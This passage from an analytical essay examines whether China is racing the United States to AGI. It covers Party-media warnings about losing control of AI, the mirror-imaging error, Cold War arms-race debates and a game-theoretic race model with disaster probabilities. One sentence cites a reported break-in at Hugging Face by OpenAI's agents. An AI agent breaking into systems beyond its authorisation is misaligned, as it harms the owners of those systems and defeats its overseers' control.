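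The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. The article said that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement in AI, systems could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, co-author of the study of China's AI policy cycles, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the article didn't call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The meaning of the key phrase is also uncertain, because the Chinese *zhineng baofa* can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

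How much weight an article in *Qiushi* carries depends on who wrote it. The first June issue of 2026 printed a speech by Xi on future industries (Qiushi, 2026), which officials would treat as guidance. A May issue carried an article on AI by Yu Xiaohui, then head of CAICT. A July commentary, signed with the pen name Wen Ping, had a title stating that technology should always remain a tool of people. The November article is therefore good evidence that the Party allows serious discussion of AI as a threat to humanity, but weak evidence that the leadership has adopted that view.

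Similar worries had already appeared in Party media. In early 2026 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the People's Daily (2026) that it was better to slow down a little than to put humanity at risk. In July *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, discussed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It said more and more people regarded loss of control as a real danger. It blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety, and rejected stopping development.

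Other officials have different priorities. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that put deepfakes and foreign influence first and cyberattacks second. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that the essay didn't mention human extinction. Two weeks after the *Qiushi* warning, the head of a provincial research academy wrote in the *People's Daily* about keeping AI under control. That article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), lists loss of control alongside false answers, misuse of data and deepfakes, and doesn't single it out as a threat to human survival.

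Xi's position is broad enough to cover all of this. In July 2026 he said AI must always remain under human control and should run both fast and steadily, like a good horse. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, interpreted this to mean that AI would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability.

### Is there a single national AGI project?

There is no public sign of a national project. Such a project would normally have a lead organisation and a budget, and would pool researchers and computing power that now belong to competitors. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and the others still buy or rent their own machines and train their own models.

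The Chinese state supports research that could lead to general AI. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, an older study from Georgetown University, describes work at about 30 organisations. Some worked on conventional AI, while others studied the brain or connections between brains and computers. The government saw this research as moving towards general AI, so the aim is not just something private founders tell investors. But the work was spread across many institutions and quite different approaches.

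Some Chinese writers want more central organisation. Yang argues that the "new whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates resources on a few important technologies, can support long and risky basic research and avoid needless duplication. Chen and Li (2026) give the state a smaller role in their *People's Daily* article *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*. They want the market to decide which technical approaches and business models succeed, with public money in support. The two articles show that the Party press hasn't settled on one model for organising AI research, though neither announces a policy.

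State media sometimes describe private labs as part of a national team. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, call Kimi K3 a member of the "China team". Moonshot had already built the model by then, so the praise doesn't show that the government directed the work.

A secret project is harder to rule out, because the filing records exclude military and internal research. But a serious one would need many advanced chips and many of the country's best researchers. Both are scarce in China, and the labs follow each other's hiring and computing power closely, so they would probably notice if the state took a large share.

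## What is a mirror-image race assumption, and does it fit China?

A mirror-image assumption is the belief that a rival has the same goals, structure and reactions as one's own side. In the AI debate, it leads people to see the United States and China as racing to build AGI, each watching the other. This description fits a few Chinese founders fairly well but the Chinese government badly.

### Two meanings of "mirror image"

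Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-speaking American psychologist, visited the Soviet Union in 1960 and asked ordinary people what they thought of the United States. He published his findings in 1961 as "The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations". The people he met described America much as Americans described the Soviet Union. Each side thought the other was the aggressor, could not be trusted, and had a government that deceived and exploited its people. Bronfenbrenner was writing about perceptions, and two peoples can hold the same hostile picture of each other and both be wrong.

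Intelligence analysts use the term for a different mistake. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a CIA handbook by the former analyst Richards Heuer, defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in its place. In 1977 American analysts had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, but many dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. South Africa saw its interests differently and later built several. India's nuclear tests in 1998 also surprised American analysts, who had assumed that fear of American sanctions would deter the new Indian government.

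Heuer accepted that an analyst who can't find out how another government thinks may have no alternative to mirror-imaging, but advised against putting much confidence in the result. He also described Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, in which analysts kept their assumptions about the enemy's strategy whenever reports of enemy preparations contradicted those assumptions.

In these cases mirror-imaging made a rival look less dangerous than it was. American hawks made the same complaint during the Cold War. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch, 1982), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, dismissed as a myth the 1960s hope that the American and Soviet systems would grow alike. In the AI debate, critics usually make the opposite complaint, that Americans are racing and so assume China is too.

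The best-known mistake of that kind concerns the atomic bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recalls that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, thought they were racing Nazi Germany, which was far behind. The project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, and the Soviet Union stole its secrets. The Bulletin argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project. That is easier to say in hindsight, and a Nazi bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one could justify a large effort.

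### Do rivals arm because of each other?

In 1974 the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter published two articles, the second titled "Rivals but No 'Race'", questioning whether the superpowers were in an arms race. The Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) prints letters from both sides of the dispute that followed. According to Gregory Jones, who prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, the articles showed that the total number of American strategic nuclear weapons had fallen. A country racing as hard as it could would be very unlikely to let its total fall.

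Paul Warnke, a supporter of arms control, answered in 1975 with the article "Apes on a Treadmill", which described both superpowers as piling up weapons that made no military sense. Whether there was a race depended partly on what people counted, and his grandson adds in the letters that Wohlstetter counted selectively. The United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile and was well ahead of the Soviet Union in ballistic missile warheads.

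In "Armaments and Arms Control" (1975), Graham Allison and Frederic Morris traced most weapons to the armed services, laboratories and contractors inside each country that wanted them. On this view, a new missile may result more from competition between a country's air force and navy than from the enemy's actions.

Later evidence from the Soviet side supports them to some extent. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cites a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on its defence industry's need for steady production. War on the Rocks gives China as another example, because it kept a small nuclear force throughout the Cold War although the American and Soviet forces were far larger.

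Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote Harold Brown, a former US defence secretary, who said of the Soviet Union, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." They support modernising American nuclear weapons, so this evidence suits them, but they don't deny that the two sides influenced each other. Gray (1982) took a similar middle position in *Understanding the Arms Race*. He agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but found it reasonable as a broad description, because each superpower saw the other as its main adversary and watched its weapons programmes closely.

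### The four premises of the AI race

People who describe an AI race usually assume that China acts as one player, wants to reach AGI first, believes the first to arrive wins, and sets its pace by America's.

Several influential American texts rely on at least some of these. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes both. OpenAI has described China as "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

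Companies also use the race to ask for new energy infrastructure, the removal of state regulation and access to copyrighted data, according to The Wire China. OpenAI warned that without these, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

These arguments rest on different premises. OpenAI's request for copyrighted data depends only on there being a strong foreign competitor, while the commission's proposal makes most sense if China is also trying to build AGI first. Aschenbrenner's argument depends least on what Chinese leaders think now, because if superintelligence would give any country that built it a decisive military advantage, the United States would have reason to worry even if China started late.

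Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but first set out the case for it. The case depends on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who controls it, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They illustrate the case with a payoff table, shown here with the United States and China as the two players. The first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's.

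| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The mirror-image assumption is that China has the same payoffs as the United States.

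With these payoffs, the United States doesn't need to know what China is doing, because racing always pays. That changes if racing is itself dangerous. Suppose the risk of losing control of AI lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, and for racing together from 2 to 1. If p is the probability that China races, then

value of racing = 2(1 − p) + 1p = 2 − p

value of holding back = 3(1 − p) + 0p = 3 − 3p.

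Racing is now better only if p is more than one half. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen, which are only illustrative. But someone who takes the risk of losing control seriously has much more reason to find out whether China is racing.

### Does China act as one player?

This is the weakest of the four premises. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. ChinaTalk concluded that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists". Some founders want AGI, policymakers want practical results, and investors waver between the two.

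In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, David Lin (2026) writes that more than thirty provincial governments support AI companies of their own choosing, sometimes against Beijing's priorities. Anhui's AI plan justifies its investments by competition with other regions rather than by national security. Lin also describes labs poaching researchers from one another in a market where all the leading companies are within a two-hour flight of each other.

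The best argument for the premise is that the state could turn the labs into one player. Lin notes that the state has the legal power to make companies follow its orders, and that the current five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China more self-reliant in technology. But so far the government has left the labs to compete.

According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they went into many smaller clusters, and much of that capacity was underused. A single player that wanted the most powerful model as soon as possible would have concentrated the chips in large clusters.

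### Is China trying to reach AGI first?

Whether the assumption fits China depends on who "China" refers to. The founders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have all named AGI as their goal, and ChinaTalk's Believer also points to official support. In 2017 the government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping, wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was moving from weak to strong AI. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong had announced AGI programmes. The Bank of China had promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, and Alibaba planned to spend more than 380 billion yuan on computing over three years.

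The Skeptic replies by looking at what the money was for. When the industry ministry named AGI as a subject for funding, the projects it described were data centres with 1,024 chips, and it put AGI on the same list as the metaverse. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spent about $300 million on dozens of small projects. The Bank of China's money was also meant for robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. A *People's Daily* article soon explained the Politburo's ambiguous 2023 phrase as AI that can do several kinds of task.

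ChinaTalk thought the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government. One of the Skeptic's arguments has since weakened. In early 2025, the major Chinese start-ups were worth no more than $3.3 billion each, apart from DeepSeek, whose value was unknown. DeepSeek has since raised more than twice that amount in one round. But American spending has grown as well. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, an average of about $162 billion each. Alibaba's 2025 plan came to about $17.5 billion a year.

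ChinaTalk also said it would revise its view if the government or major investors started pooling resources and talking differently about AGI. By late 2026 the talk had changed a little, as the Party's theory journal had warned of an intelligence explosion, but there was still no public sign of pooled resources.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke go further in The Wire China, arguing that China is not racing to AGI at all and that the race is between American companies. They write that most influential Chinese policy advisers see today's AI methods as a step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders want AI to raise productivity and help the economy move away from cheap exports. The government has also given more attention to AI safety. In February 2025, with its support, leading Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

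This argument is persuasive about the government but applies much less to the labs, whose founders may want AGI whether or not the Politburo does. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also want the United States and China to cooperate on AI risks, which is easier to recommend if China isn't racing.

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Chinese companies are running several other races, over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Moonshot, for example, trained a reasoning model to work with 4-bit numbers, which need less memory. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone with an assistant that operates apps for the user. Chinese companies are also racing to mass-produce humanoid robots. Chan mentions DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions who do talk about AGI.

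However, efficiency may not be a separate race. A lab that needs half as much computing power to train a model can use the saving to train a better one. Chan agrees that Chinese labs became efficient partly because they lacked chips and money. ChinaTalk's Believer concludes that these labs would build huge clusters if they could get the chips.

One decision that Chan describes is evidence against the Believer. When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government limited imports to help its own chipmakers. A government that wanted AGI within a few years would probably have taken every chip it could get. But Beijing might have limited imports because it was preparing for a contest lasting decades, so the decision is better evidence that it was in no hurry than that it had no interest in AGI.

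### Does China believe that the first to arrive wins?

Few prominent Chinese statements describe AI as a race that one country will win for good. Gao called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition", which makes it very important but doesn't imply a permanent winner. Wu argued for AGI by pointing to the size of the industry it would create, and Liang doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment.

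The labs' actions are better evidence than their leaders' statements. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their strongest models, and the government has supported open models. People who expected the first AGI to dominate all others would be unlikely to give their competitors such a good starting point. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also notes that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing so far.

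But a lab that is behind loses little by publishing, and it might stop publishing once it took the lead. The third premise would look much stronger if Chinese models overtook American ones and regulators at the same time imposed the limits on foreign access that they were reportedly considering.

The belief in a finish line may also be false. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent AI. Other analysts expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly. If they are right, the Americans who hold this belief have misunderstood the contest.

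### Does China set its pace by America's?

The mirror image fits better here. ChatGPT set off the hundred models war, and Chinese labs still take many of their technical goals from American labs. But they have cut prices and rushed out models mainly in response to each other. The 1995 Pentagon study found a similar mix of foreign and domestic causes in the Soviet Union.

The Chinese government has been willing to go more slowly than the companies. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China "will not blindly follow trends" or join in unrestrained international competition. ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm Americans, which is possible. The government's approval process is stronger evidence because it delayed Baidu's Ernie Bot for five months in 2023, although a lab can train its next model while it waits.

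### Could the United States provoke a race?

Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing to superintelligence but might start if it came to believe the United States was. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state arms out of fear, another sees the new weapons as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe, even though both may have wanted only safety.

They see three dangers in such a race. The United States might lose it. The race could lead to war, perhaps over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. And labs in a hurry might be less careful about safety and lose control of a superintelligent system. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

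The argument depends on a version of the fourth premise, because the United States can provoke China only if China reacts to it. If Chinese labs react mostly to one another, American restraint won't slow them much. Trachtenberg and colleagues make the same objection about nuclear weapons. They found no evidence that American restraint had led other countries to hold back.

The Chinese government might react even if the labs didn't. If it decided that the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, it could move the chips and researchers now spread across many companies into one project. American talk of a race would then have helped to create the single opponent that Americans had assumed they faced. Holding back is also risky, because the United States would have a smaller lead if China began such a project for reasons of its own.

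### Domestic rivalry as a national strength

Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American and Chinese AI industries are "not mirror images". In the United States, the contest at the frontier is mostly between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has many more companies with competitive models. Gul considers this partly an advantage, because others can take over if one or two fail, and because it is harder for foreigners to guess where the next strong model will come from.

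His best example is Meituan, the food delivery company. In June 2026 it released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month LongCat was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter. Xiaomi's models accounted for almost a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens within a year of their first release. Gul expects different Chinese companies to beat American companies in different areas, as ByteDance has done in video generation with Seedance. Lin, too, thinks market forces explain China's rise in AI as much as state direction does.

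Gul's count of "dozens" of competitive companies is probably too high, since his list includes Baichuan, which had already dropped out. Rivalry also divides scarce chips among companies. A million chips can fill ten clusters of 100,000 or a hundred clusters of 10,000. If the best models need the largest clusters, a country with a hundred small ones will produce many good models but no leading one.

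Still, domestic rivalry gives race advocates their best answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. Chinese labs may push AI forward as fast as they can because they fear one another, whatever the government intends. American labs had to compete with the reasoning models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba released in late 2024, just as they would have if a ministry had ordered them.

American labs also race each other with their own money, and nobody concludes from this that America isn't racing. The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project therefore can't settle whether China is racing.

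Domestic rivalry also matters for American safety plans. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" and then use part of it to make AI safe. A lead of about three months over the best open Chinese model leaves little time for that, whatever the Chinese labs' motives.

But companies compete to provide what customers will pay for, and in China that has often meant cheaper models rather than the most capable ones. Chinese labs have also caught up partly by learning from American models, which can't take them past the leader. So far, domestic rivalry has helped keep the gap with American models small but hasn't closed it.

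### American labs are not one bloc either

Analysts who distinguish DeepSeek from Alibaba sometimes still write about "the United States" as if it had a single AI strategy. Gul says the US makes "moonshot attempts" at AGI. That describes OpenAI and Anthropic much better than Amazon, which makes most of its profit from cloud computing, or Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone. Even OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices to take customers from each other in autumn 2026.

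American experts and administrations also disagree about AGI. OpenAI's Sam Altman has long expected it much sooner than Yann LeCun has, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the Biden administration reportedly limited chip exports partly to keep a lead in AGI. The Trump administration at first seemed more doubtful about AGI and cared more about getting other countries to use American technology.

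A Chinese official who mistook OpenAI's submissions for official American policy would make the same error as an American who mistook Liang's ambitions for official Chinese policy. Both would see a united and determined opponent, much as the people in Bronfenbrenner's study did.

### Why the number of players matters

The danger of a race also changes if many labs are competing instead of two countries. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this with the following rules.

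- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures the teams' "enmity", or how much they mind losing to each other.

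When µ is large, ability decides most races. When µ is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

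se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams because a team is harmed by its own carelessness only if it wins. With many teams, each is unlikely to win and so has less reason to be careful.

If µ = 1 and e = 0.5, then with two teams s = 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk of disaster. Eight Chinese labs took part in the price changes of 2026. With eight teams, s = 1/(0.5 × 8) = 0.25, and the risk is 75%. Adding the three leading American labs makes eleven teams and raises the risk to 82%.

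The choice of s also depends on what the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second. In both cases s again can't exceed 1. The table gives the probability of disaster for e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 8 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 6 | 8 teams, µ = 6 |
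|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 80% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 78% | 8.1% | 28% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team's capability is public, the danger rises because the leader of a larger field tends to have a smaller lead. The exception is the middle row with µ = 6, where eight teams are slightly safer than two because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats seven others. AI labs publish many of their test results, so they are probably closer to the bottom row than the top one.

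In the top row, the risk depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of rivals (n), so two bitter rivals with e = 1 run the same 50% risk as eight milder ones with e = 0.25. The mirror-image picture may assume too few players and too much hostility between them, and these errors would partly cancel out. Chinese labs use one another's published methods, but that doesn't show how much each would mind losing.

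Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. By the same formula, merging eight labs into two national projects would reduce the danger only if enmity rose less than fourfold. Two governments that had taken over their countries' labs might well be at least four times as hostile to each other as the labs had been.

### What the model leaves out

The model rests on the third premise of the race picture, that the first AI determines the whole outcome. If several labs can do well with similar systems, as they do now, a lab loses less by coming second and has less reason to cut corners.

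The race model also gives every team the same enmity and an independent, random capability. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement. In reality, Moonshot might mind losing to Alibaba more or less than losing to OpenAI. Chinese labs also build on each other's open models and compete for the same chips, so their capabilities are not independent.

Governments are missing too. The Chinese regulator can delay a careless company's product, although it mostly tests for political content. Customers may also reward some kinds of safety, since a bank won't buy a model that leaks its data. Nobody has measured µ or e for real labs, so the percentages in the table can't be used as forecasts.
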